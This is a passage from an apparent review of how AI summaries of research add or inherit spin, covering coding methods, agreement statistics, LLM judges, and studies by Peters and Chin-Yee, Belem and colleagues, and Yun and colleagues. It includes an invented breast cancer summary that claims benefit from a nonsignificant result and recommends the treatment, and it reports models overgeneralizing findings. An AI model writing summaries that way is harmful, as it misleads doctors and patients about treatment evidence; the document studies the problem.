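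The first row of the table is the least reliable. Trial investigators usually have to register a primary outcome, but machine-learning researchers may not indicate which benchmark they planned to rely on. A coder then can't tell whether they picked the favourable one after seeing the results, and should record the question as open. In *DeSpin*, Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues (2020) doubted that medical categories would transfer to other fields at all. They argued that each field first needs its own study of what spin looks like there, as Boutron's and Lazarus's groups provided for medicine. Coders should therefore treat the table as a starting point and expect to revise it after a pilot.

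### A worked example

The breast cancer trial that Yun and colleagues reprint is a good test case. The trial's primary outcome was progression, with a hazard ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, p = 0.43), yet the abstract called treatment A "at least as effective" as comparator B and "an additional treatment option".

The following summary is invented. No model wrote it, and the numbers are there only for reference.

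> (1) This trial compared treatment A with comparator B in 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer. (2) Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B. (3) The median time to progression was 5.4 months with treatment A and 3.4 months with comparator B. (4) Responses to treatment A also lasted significantly longer. (5) Both treatments were well tolerated. (6) Treatment A slows the disease and should be offered to women whose cancer progresses on tamoxifen.

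A coder with the abstract and the full article might code it like this:

| Claim | In the source abstract | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial and patients | Same | No spin |
| 2. "At least as effective" | Same | Inherited: equivalence claimed from a nonsignificant difference |
| 3. 5.4 and 3.4 months | Same figures, with the hazard ratio and p-value | Added: uncertainty omitted |
| 4. Longer responses | Same | Inherited: emphasis on a favourable secondary outcome |
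| 5. "Well tolerated" | Same | Open until the coder has checked the article's data on harms |
| 6a. "Slows the disease" | Absent | Added: benefit claimed from a nonsignificant difference |
| 6b. "Should be offered" | "An additional treatment option" | Added: unjustified advice for clinical practice |

Whether sentence 2 is spin depends on how much worse a result the investigators had agreed in advance to accept. The upper end of the confidence interval is a 14% higher rate of progression on treatment A, so "at least as effective" would have been a fair conclusion with a limit of 25% but not with a limit of 10%. The abstract gives no limit, so the investigators can't claim to have met one.

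Sentence 3 is literally true, and some coders might accept it as a simplification. But a median of 5.4 months is 59% longer than one of 3.4, while the hazard ratio suggests a rate of progression only 8% lower. Each median depends on one point of a group's curve, whereas the hazard ratio uses the whole follow-up. A reader who sees only the medians will think that treatment A delays progression by two months, when the data are compatible with no benefit. The abstract reported the p-value, so in this example the omission would have been introduced by the model.

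Sentences 4 and 5 are harder to code. When Boutron's group rewrote the abstract to remove its spin, they kept both the longer responses and the good tolerability. But they paired the longer responses with a plain statement that treatment A was not more effective, while the invented summary uses them to support a claim that it works. The summary also omits that the response rate was 17.5% for both treatments.

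Using the omissions checklist, the coder finds that the original abstract lacks two results that Boutron and colleagues restored in their version: deaths in each group and time to treatment failure, which was similar in both groups (hazard ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.77 to 1.19). A coder who had only the original abstract could not tell that these results were missing.

### Counting the pairs

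Researchers can now label each source and each summary as spun or clean, then count the source-summary pairs with each combination of labels. In this invented example, a model summarised 100 sources, 20 of which contain spin.

| | Summary has spin | Summary is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source has spin | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Source is clean | 17 | 63 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Spin appears in 20% of the sources and 35% of the summaries, a net increase of 15 percentage points. The model added spin when summarizing 17 of the 80 clean sources, or 21%. The net increase is lower because calculating it means subtracting the 2 summaries that left out their source's spin and dividing by all 100 sources. The model also kept the spin from 18 of the 20 spun sources, or 90%, which can't be determined from the net increase alone.

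Very different models can produce the same net increase in spin. A model that removed the spin from all 20 spun sources but added spin to 35 clean ones would also end with 35 spun summaries. A study that reports only the two totals can't distinguish this model from the first one.

The test for whether the increase could be due to chance uses only the pairs that changed. Here 17 summaries gained spin and 2 lost it. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 time in 1,000. The rate of added spin is less certain, because with 80 clean sources its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 31%.

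However, counting whole texts has the serious weakness of missing claims that a summary adds. The invented breast cancer summary would count only as one of the 18 that kept their source's spin, even though it adds a claim that the treatment slows the disease and a recommendation that doctors use it. Studies should therefore also report the number of added claims.

### How well two coders agree

Suppose two coders read the same 100 texts, each finds spin in 50, and their labels match on 80. If they had assigned labels at random at these rates, both would have chosen "spin" for about 25 texts and "clean" for about 25, so they would have agreed on about 50 by chance. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6.

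The same 80% agreement can be worthless if spin is rare. If each coder finds spin in only 10 of 100 texts, they would agree on 82 by chance alone, and kappa falls to −0.11. In that case, the two coders never flagged the same text.

One item on Tier and colleagues' checklist was whether an abstract hid results favouring the comparison treatment. The coders agreed on 92.5% of trials, but kappa was only 0.10, because 154 of the 160 trials had no such results to hide. Kappa was 0.78 for missing adverse events, which are easy to check, and 0.28 for unjustified recommendations. Trial authors often wrote that a treatment "seems promising", and the coders had no rule for whether that is a recommendation. Tier and colleagues suggest writing such rules in advance, with several examples for each.

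Agreement on whether a text contains any spin can be higher. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, which covers 66 allergy and immunology trials, reported a kappa of 0.67. A kappa of 0.6 in a study of AI summaries would therefore be close to what is usual in medicine, but the study should also report kappa for each category.

### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. In 2020, Koroleva and colleagues presented DeSpin, the first tool built to detect spin. It combined hand-written rules with small language models, each trained for one job such as finding the primary outcome. One of its rules flags any statement that two treatments are similar unless the text has signs that the trial was designed to show similarity. The code for sentence 2 above is based on the same reasoning.

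DeSpin's rules for finding statements about changes within one group caught 91% of them, but only 53% of the sentences they flagged in whole abstracts were correct matches. Restricting the search to results and conclusions raised that share to 72%. Koroleva and colleagues believed that nobody could fully automate the task, and they left the final decision to the user.

General-purpose models now do some of these tasks. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested whether models could tell when two descriptions referred to the same outcome, as "glycaemic control" and the blood-sugar measure HbA1c do. The best combination scored 0.78 on F1, which penalises both missed matches and false ones. Earlier models trained specifically for the task scored 0.87 to 0.90, but on a somewhat easier version of the data. The general-purpose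 models were also tiny by 2026 standards, so the result shows little about what current systems can do.

In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types. The model then classified each of the 60 cancer abstracts from Boutron's experiment four times. Half of the abstracts contained spin and half had been rewritten to remove it. The model flagged every abstract with spin all four times (100% sensitivity) and correctly passed 91% of the rewritten ones (specificity). Perlis then ran it on 663 abstracts from three leading psychiatry journals, and it found possible or probable spin in 296 (44.6%).

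Perlis acknowledges that false alarms may have inflated the 44.6% figure. If the model catches every spun abstract and wrongly flags 9% of clean ones, the true rate would be about 39%. Across the 95% confidence interval for specificity (86% to 95%), the true rate would range from about 36% to 42%.

Even this correction assumes that the model performs as well on psychiatry abstracts as on the test set, which is doubtful. The test abstracts all came from null trials, and the contrast between the spun and rewritten versions was unusually sharp. The psychiatry abstracts included successful trials and meta-analyses, where it is harder to judge how much enthusiasm the results justify.

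False alarms matter even more when researchers count added spin. In the paired example, even if none of the summaries of the 80 spin-free sources contained spin, a coder with 91% specificity would flag about 7 of them. Coder errors could therefore account for a large part of the 17 apparent cases of added spin.

Another approach is to ask a model about a trial's result instead of asking it to judge spin. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. They first showed the models only the abstract's conclusion, and later the title and whole abstract. The best model, GPT-o1, was right for 92% of trials from the conclusion alone and 97% from the title and whole abstract. For 10 trials, it wrongly judged the result positive from the conclusion but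 corrected itself after seeing the fuller text.

Six of those 10 conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome, one reported a benefit in a subgroup, and one mixed up primary and secondary outcomes. The other two were false alarms, in which the conclusion correctly praised the comparison treatment but the model failed to identify it as the comparison. Researchers could apply the same test to AI summaries, since the question has a definite answer. But it would only catch spin about the primary outcome, and only when the spin is strong enough to make the model answer incorrectly.

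### Judging claims against evidence

James and colleagues' RIGOURATE is the most developed attempt outside medicine. It scores claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). Eight models picked out 10,641 claims from 872 papers, found the relevant passages, figures and tables in each paper, and scored each claim against them. They scored each claim again with the paper's reviewer comments included.

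James and colleagues took a paper's claim about how a training method rearranges a model's internal representations of sentences and rewrote it at several strengths. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. A version that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. These scores are sensible, but the versions also differed in how cautious they sounded, so we can't tell from them whether a hedged claim with poor evidence would get the high score it deserves.

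In a small human check, two researchers rated 30 claims. The agreement between their ratings and the models' scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle ratings on a scale. James and colleagues also trained a smaller model to predict the average of the eight models' scores, and its predictions improved when its input included figures and tables as well as text. However, better predictions here mean closer agreement with the eight models, which may share the same mistakes.

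Liao and colleagues found that a model judge can leave many claims unresolved. They had a model compile an evidence sheet for each of 20 computer science papers, listing the methods and results without the paper's interpretations. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared 482 claims from the papers with the sheets. It labelled 52% supported and 5% overstated or contradicted. Most of the rest were explanations that the results could not settle, or claims about facts missing from the sheets.

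Two doctoral students then labelled 40 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. Both agreed with the judge on 9 of the 12 claims it had called supported, but on none of the 12 it had called overstated or contradicted. Those last 12 are a small sample, but they were about half of all the claims the judge had called overstated or contradicted. The students agreed with each other on 30 of the 40 claims (kappa 0.66), so their labelling was not simply erratic.

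The model misjudged the evidence it was given as judge. The evidence sheets don't explain its errors, because the students had the same sheets. Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from the model's labels.

The evidence sheets were probably a problem as well. Two other students read the full papers to check the 46 claims that a model had withdrawn during revision, along with the 12 others. They agreed that the model had changed 48 of these claims, and both rated 20 of the 48 as overstated or contradicted. The judge with the evidence sheets had rated only about 3 of the 46 that way. The two sets of claims aren't identical, but they overlap enough to suggest that the judge missed many real overclaims. Like a human coder, a judge of AI summaries needs the full article. With only an abstract or a digest, it can't find the deaths missing from the breast cancer summary, or notice that a claim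 rests on an experiment that was never run.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did far better at another task in the same study. Liao and colleagues inserted unfounded caveats and doubts into paragraphs, and the model recognised 97% of them as having no basis in the source. It could tell whether a caveat appeared in a source text but not whether results justified a claim. Good performance on one coding task therefore doesn't reliably predict good performance on another.

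Breaking the judgement into narrow questions may help a little. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) tested ways of judging whether answers in four languages were faithful to their sources in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*. A model averaged 76.7% accuracy with a single question, and two existing checklist methods reached 77.5% and 78.1%. Their own method, which reached 81.6%, also uses separate questions but learns from human-labelled examples how much each one should count.

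Any study that uses a model judge should therefore have people code a sample of the same material, including both human-written and machine-written texts. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), a study of how models change the tone of scientific citations, did this and found similar agreement between judge and people on machine-written sentences (kappa 0.51) and human-written ones (0.60). *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) shows the risk of relying on one overall agreement figure. Two judges' scores for 320 summaries agreed moderately with experts' ratings of consistency (alpha 0.64 and 0.53), but agreement on fluency was worse than chance.

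The sample that people check must include summaries the judge passed as well as ones it flagged, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed spin. Researchers can then correct the overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,000 summaries. People check 50 of the flagged summaries and find spin in 25, then check 50 of the others and find spin in 5. They can estimate that half of the 300 and a tenth of the other 700 contain spin, or 220 summaries in total. That lowers the rate from 30% to 22%, and by the same estimate the judge missed about a third of the spun summaries.

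## The test of 4,900 chatbot summaries

The best-known evidence that chatbots overstate research comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models and had people code them. Journalists often misread an odds ratio from the study as meaning that chatbots are five times more likely than human experts to overgeneralize.

Earlier work had found the problem but had not measured its direction. In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and an older model, GPT-3.5, for four-sentence summaries of Cochrane reviews, and medical experts checked them for errors. One summary presented certain antipsychotic drugs as effective against psychosis in dementia, although the review had found a negligible effect. Another didn't specify the type of dementia, which made the review's conclusion too broad.

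Tang and colleagues also described a "certainty illusion", in which a summary is more or less certain than its source. In their example, a review had moderate-certainty evidence that a procedure inside the blood vessels, when added to usual treatment, raised the short-term risk of stroke and death, but the summary conveyed low confidence in this finding. Although the summary is too cautious, this error is a form of spin because playing down evidence of harm makes a treatment look better.

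### How the test worked

Peters and Chin-Yee took 25 abstracts from each of eight leading journals, working backwards from December 2023. Four were general medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and four covered science more broadly, including *Nature*. They also took 100 full articles reporting clinical studies. An expert had already summarized each article in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

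The test used three kinds of prompt. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had worked well in an earlier study. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

The coders looked for three kinds of shift between a source and its summary:

- **Quantified to generic.** A generic is an unquantified statement about a whole category. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group.
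- **Past to present tense.** An abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- **Description to recommendation.** An abstract described its results as supporting a Mediterranean diet for patients with heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

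A text counted as "generalized" if at least one of its conclusions was generic, used the present tense or made a recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. Two coders classified the texts, and a third, who didn't know which ones came from models, reclassified 100 of them. Agreement was high (kappas from 0.79 to 0.95). The first two coders aren't described as blinded, so they may have known which texts came from models, but the high agreement suggests that this didn't distort the results much.

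### Results by model

All ten models summarised the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had generalized conclusions. The odds ratios below compare each model's summaries with the original abstracts and come from a regression that adjusts for the prompt and other settings.

| Model | Generalized, simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% | 1.7 (not significant) |
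| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | – | 2.6 |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – | 0.9 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% | 9.0 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – | 2.4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – | 2.3 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% | 3.2 |

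None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had generalized conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did. The confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from just under 1 to about 5.5, so the regression was too imprecise to rule out a large increase. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science, which is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

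The paired counts are more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of 2, a split so uneven that chance would produce it less than once in 10,000 times. By the same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tended to broaden conclusions with the simple prompt (14 broadened, 3 narrowed), but the tendency was not clear with the accuracy prompt (8 broadened, 4 narrowed).

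Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tend to be worse. On the simple prompt, the six newer models averaged 52%, compared with 38.5% for the four older ones. However, almost all of the gap comes from ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. The other four newer models averaged 39.5%, almost the same as the older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the trend may arise because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer confident, widely applicable statements. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

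### What "five times more likely" means

To compare the models with experts, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the 100 full articles, producing 600 summaries. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in these as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

The study's own abstract describes this result as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with percentages. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of all 200 abstracts, written with the simple prompt, show how much that matters:

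| | Generalized | Restricted | Percentage generalized | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 108 | 92 | 54% | 108 / 92 = 1.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's summaries | 141 | 59 | 70.5% | 141 / 59 = 2.39 |

The odds of a generalized conclusion were 2.39 for summaries and 1.17 for abstracts, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.0. But a summary was only about 1.3 times as likely as an abstract to have one (70.5% versus 54%). The gap between the two measures grows as the outcome becomes more common, because odds can rise without limit while a percentage can't exceed 100. LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39, but its summaries were about 4.5 times as likely as the abstracts to have a generalized conclusion (89% versus 20%).

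The percentages implied by an odds ratio of 4.85 therefore depend on how often the experts generalized. If 10% of the experts' summaries had generalized conclusions, 35% of the models' summaries would, or 3.5 times the experts' rate. If 40% of the experts' summaries did, 76% of the models' would, or 1.9 times the experts' rate. If the experts generalized in more than about 21% of their summaries, the models could not be 4.85 times as likely to do so, because their percentage would exceed 100.

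The odds ratio of 4.85 also combines results from models that differed widely. GPT-4 Turbo produced 400 of the 600 summaries, and in one batch its odds ratio against the experts was only 2.1, compared with 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude or LLaMA model.

News reports introduced further errors. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* includes LLaMA in the comparison with experts and attributes the result to all 4,900 summaries. Dolan (2025), in *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies*, writes that newer models' summaries were "up to 73% more likely" to overgeneralize. With the accuracy prompt, 93% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries generalized, compared with 20% of the abstracts, a difference of 73 percentage points. Dolan's wording understates the effect, because the summaries were 4.65 times as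 likely as the abstracts to generalize.

Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study assessed only whether conclusions were broader than the source, not whether they were inaccurate.

The comparison also depends on the choice of experts. *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers may have stronger reasons to exaggerate. In the British study of university press releases, a third of the releases made stronger causal claims than the paper did. Chatbots might therefore compare better with press officers than with these experts, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this.

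### Asking for accuracy

Surprisingly, asking for accuracy seemed to make generalized conclusions more likely. The odds of one were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple prompt (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).

The effect varied greatly between models. Six models summarised the medical abstracts with all three prompts, and their average rate rose from 52.5% with the simple prompt to 64.3% with the accuracy prompt. DeepSeek's increase from 46% to 87% accounts for more than half of that rise. ChatGPT-4o's rate rose by 15 points and LLaMA 3.3's by 4, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 7.

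Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant can't help thinking of one. But DeepSeek's rate also rose to 68% with the systematic prompt, which asked for careful work rather than warning against errors. At least for DeepSeek, part of the effect may come from adding almost any instruction. The study tested only one wording of the accuracy request, so it is weak evidence about such requests in general.

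Lowering the temperature, by contrast, appeared to help. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at 0 the model nearly always picks the most probable one. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. If 70% of summaries had generalized conclusions at 0.7, about 36% would at 0. Many chatbot websites don't let users change the temperature, so mainly programmers can use this remedy.

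### Whether the measure captures exaggeration

Peters and Chin-Yee list three kinds of shift, but a text's classification seems to have depended only on verb tense. They published a breakdown by type for the four older models, covering eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that changed from past to present tense equals the number counted as overgeneralized. With the simple prompt, for example, 41 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries changed tense and 41 were counted as overgeneralized.

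The definitions probably explain this match. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too, so any text with either also has a present-tense conclusion. The headline rates therefore appear to show how often a summary has at least one present-tense conclusion. Such a count gives the same weight to the dulaglutide summary, which dropped the dose and duration and added that the drug is safe, as to the coffee summary, whose change of tense was harmless.

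Journal style also strongly affects the results. The 108 originals with generalized conclusions included 88 of the 100 abstracts from the broader science journals but only 20 medical abstracts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo raised the number of generalized conclusions from 20 to 50 for the medical abstracts but only from 88 to 91 for the others. The other three older models produced no increase outside medicine. Peters and Chin-Yee note that top medical journals commonly report results in the past tense. Much of what the study measured may be chatbots failing to follow that convention.

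Turning a description into a recommendation is the most consequential of the three shifts because it tells readers what to do. It was rare. In 800 summaries written with the simple prompt, the older models added recommendations to 19 and removed them from 30. The frequency may depend on the task. *Sci2Pol*, a test in which models turned scientific papers into policy briefs, found that they often added speculative recommendations beyond the study's scope, perhaps because readers expect a policy brief to recommend something.

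Grawitch defends broader wording as ordinary inference, and also argues that authors routinely generalize further in their discussion sections than these chatbots did. Thelwall (2026) found some evidence against the second claim in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* An OpenAI model rated how strongly 14,149 articles stated their main result in different sections. In six of the eight journals, the discussion made a weaker claim than any other section rated, including the abstract.

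Thelwall didn't check the ratings against human readers, and the journals were not the elite ones Peters and Chin-Yee used. But if abstracts often claim more than the discussion sections do, that is another reason, separate from Grawitch's, to question judging summaries by their faithfulness to the abstract.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that members of the public want to know what results mean for them now. They defend using the source as the standard by arguing that someone who asks only for a summary hasn't asked for a broader conclusion, and that the original researchers may have avoided one because they lacked the evidence. Peters told Live Science that generalization can seem harmless or even helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

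That defence is convincing for dulaglutide, where a doctor could want to know the dose and the duration, but much less convincing for the coffee summary. The study provides good evidence that many chatbots of its time worded claims more broadly than their sources did, but it doesn't show how many of those changes would mislead anyone.

### How people and models interpret generics

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the wording affects readers. They recruited 432 people: 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 people with advanced degrees. Most of the second group worked in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions, in 50 separate chats each.

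The study used 18 one-sentence conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each had a generic version, a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each finding applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to engage with it further.

Across all participants, including the models, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied, and hedged conclusions scored 0.30 points lower. Tense modestly affects interpretation. Past-tense conclusions also scored higher on credibility, though by only 0.05 points, so writers may not need generics to be believed.

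Laypeople rated the same generics as applying more widely than experts did, by 0.32 points compared with psychologists and 0.48 compared with biomedical researchers. The models' ratings were higher still, exceeding the laypeople's by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. The two models also rated generics as more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 and 0.69 points respectively.

Laypeople also read past-tense claims broadly. Switching from a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely a finding applied by about half a point more than it lowered laypeople's. This weakens one of the remedies Peters and Chin-Yee proposed, that developers make chatbots report results in the past tense, because a lay reader might still take a past-tense finding to apply to nearly everyone.

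The researchers also asked people and chatbots which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Among people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the generic wording, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording in 52% of its chats, while DeepSeek usually chose "suggests" (56%) or the past tense (40%).

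These preferences might help explain why chatbots write generics, but the experiment didn't test whether a model's ratings predict its summaries. Fifty chats with one model aren't comparable to 50 people, because they all sample the same system. Participants also saw each conclusion on its own, whereas someone reading a summary usually has some context. Peters and colleagues note that a high rating may reflect only how broad a sentence sounds, not a belief that the finding applies that widely.

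### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of the ten models in March 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated their full design on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledges that a test on one article is only an anecdote.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large test. It examined whether models change how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it. Its main experiments used single sentences. Models paraphrased 397 scientific findings or rewrote them as news, and paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for patients. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty.

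Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgements correlated better with the average human view (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34). But the human raters agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha about 0.25), so individual judgements of certainty are noisy.

For the larger models, Belem and colleagues report results on two of the tasks:

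| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three models raised the certainty of radiology findings more often than they lowered it. In news rewriting, however, GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain. Models from 2026 therefore still commonly lean towards stronger claims, but this depends on the model and the task.

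Some of the changes in the news task may reflect how journalists write. When Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to news sentences written by people, the level of certainty differed from that of the original finding in 24% of cases, compared with 40% to 75% for the models. The comparison isn't fair, because the human writers had different aims and more context, but it suggests that journalists' writing habits don't explain all of the models' changes.

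Belem and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to Peters and Chin-Yee's, in which the tasks included summarising whole abstracts. Five mostly smaller models worked on 500 abstracts and made 11% to 23% of the claims sound more certain. They did this 3 to 11 times as often as they made claims sound less certain. Belem and colleagues treat the result as initial evidence because they had not checked this version of their measure against human judgements.

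They also tested whether a model strengthens claims because it already agrees with them. They asked each model what it believed about each scientific finding and found no meaningful relationship between those answers and the changes in certainty.

Two of Peters and Chin-Yee's practical findings did not hold in the other study. Setting the temperature to 0 made changes in certainty more common for every model tested, and most of the extra changes were increases. The two studies measured different things on different tasks, so it is unclear which result applies to research summaries today, and a low temperature is not a dependable remedy.

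Asking for accuracy also did not backfire when Belem and colleagues added instructions one at a time, first to keep the meaning, then to leave out unsupported content, and finally to preserve the original's certainty. The share of paraphrased scientific findings that sounded more certain than the original fell from 26.7% to 25.8%, 24.6% and 19.4% as each instruction was added. Instructions about matching stated confidence to the evidence also helped newer models write research reports from many sources.

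Even with all three instructions, about 40% of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty. The instruction to preserve certainty mainly made increases and decreases about equally common.

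## Twenty-two models reading spun cancer abstracts

Peters and Chin-Yee's test could not detect inherited spin, but Yun and colleagues looked for it in a study first posted in February 2025. They gave 22 language models the 30 pairs of spun and rewritten cancer abstracts from Boutron's experiment with clinicians. Both abstracts in a pair describe the same trial, so if a model's answers consistently differ between them, the cause must be how the abstracts present the trial.

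Seven of the models were commercial products, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other 15 were models anyone can download, and seven of those had extra training on medical text.

The models did three tasks. First, they read a definition of spin and answered yes or no when asked if an abstract contained it. Second, they used a scale from 0 to 10 to answer the five questions that Boutron's group had asked clinicians, including how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The prompt for these ratings didn't mention spin and required only a number, with no explanation. Third, they rewrote each abstract in plain language.

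### Good detectors were still swayed

Half of the abstracts contained spin, so guessing would be right about half the time. The models averaged 67% accuracy, and the best reached 97%, or about 58 of the 60 abstracts. Six models exceeded 80%. A few scored exactly 50% because they gave the same answer for every abstract. In Perlis's test on the same abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo labeled 96% of them correctly, so the best models of that generation could do this task.

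Spin raised the models' ratings much more than clinicians'. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial after the spun abstract than after the rewritten one, compared with 0.71 points for clinicians. All 22 models had a larger difference than the clinicians' average, and for 21 of them the difference exceeded the upper limit of the clinicians' 95% confidence interval (1.35).

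One of the pairs comes from the colposcopy trial. GPT-4o Mini rated the extra technique 7 out of 10 after reading the original abstract and 3 after reading the rewritten one.

The six models that were best at detecting spin were still swayed by it more than the clinicians were. Among the commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the smallest differences, at 2.50 points each, more than three times the clinicians' figure.

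One likely reason is that the rating prompt didn't mention spin, while the detection prompt included a definition of spin and a direct question about it. When rating, the model would have had to check unprompted whether the conclusion matched the results, and lower its rating if it didn't. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found a similar gap in newer models. Two of them could often recognise conflicting evidence even when they had given a one-sided verdict on it.

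Detection may also have been easier than it looks. In both pairs that Yun and colleagues reprint, the rewritten abstract concludes that the treatment was "not more effective than" the comparison. A model could label such abstracts correctly by noticing a blunt negative sentence, without working out whether the results support the conclusion. The best model's 97% accuracy may therefore overstate how well it understood what was wrong with the spun versions.

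Neither medical training nor size helped much. The difference averaged 3.1 points for the commercial models, 3.6 for the general-purpose downloadable ones and 3.4 for the medical ones. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) had a difference of 4.40 points, twice that of the version with 8 billion.

But a small difference doesn't always reflect good judgement. The medical model BioMedGPT had the smallest difference, 1.24 points, which fell to exactly zero when the prompt also indicated whether the abstract contained spin. It may have given nearly every abstract the same score. A model that rated every treatment 5 out of 10 would also show no difference, but its ratings would be useless.

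### How much of the difference is a mistake

The two abstracts in a pair differ in the data they report as well as in their wording. The original colposcopy abstract highlights the larger gain among women with mildly abnormal smears and leaves out the detection rates for all the women. Someone who reads only that abstract sees more favorable evidence than someone who reads only the rewritten one, and can reasonably rate the technique somewhat higher. The ideal difference between the ratings is therefore above zero, at least for this pair.

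It is probably well below four points, though. Even the spun abstract includes two details that a careful reader would take as warnings: the result concerns one group of women, and the p-value comes from a one-sided test.

The clinicians read the same pairs of abstracts, with the same data missing, and their ratings differed far less between versions, so the missing data are unlikely to explain most of the models' difference of 3.38. But the clinicians' figure isn't the correct answer either. They gave the treatments low ratings in both versions, perhaps because people who run cancer trials expect most new treatments to disappoint, and readers who start out that sceptical have less room to be swayed.

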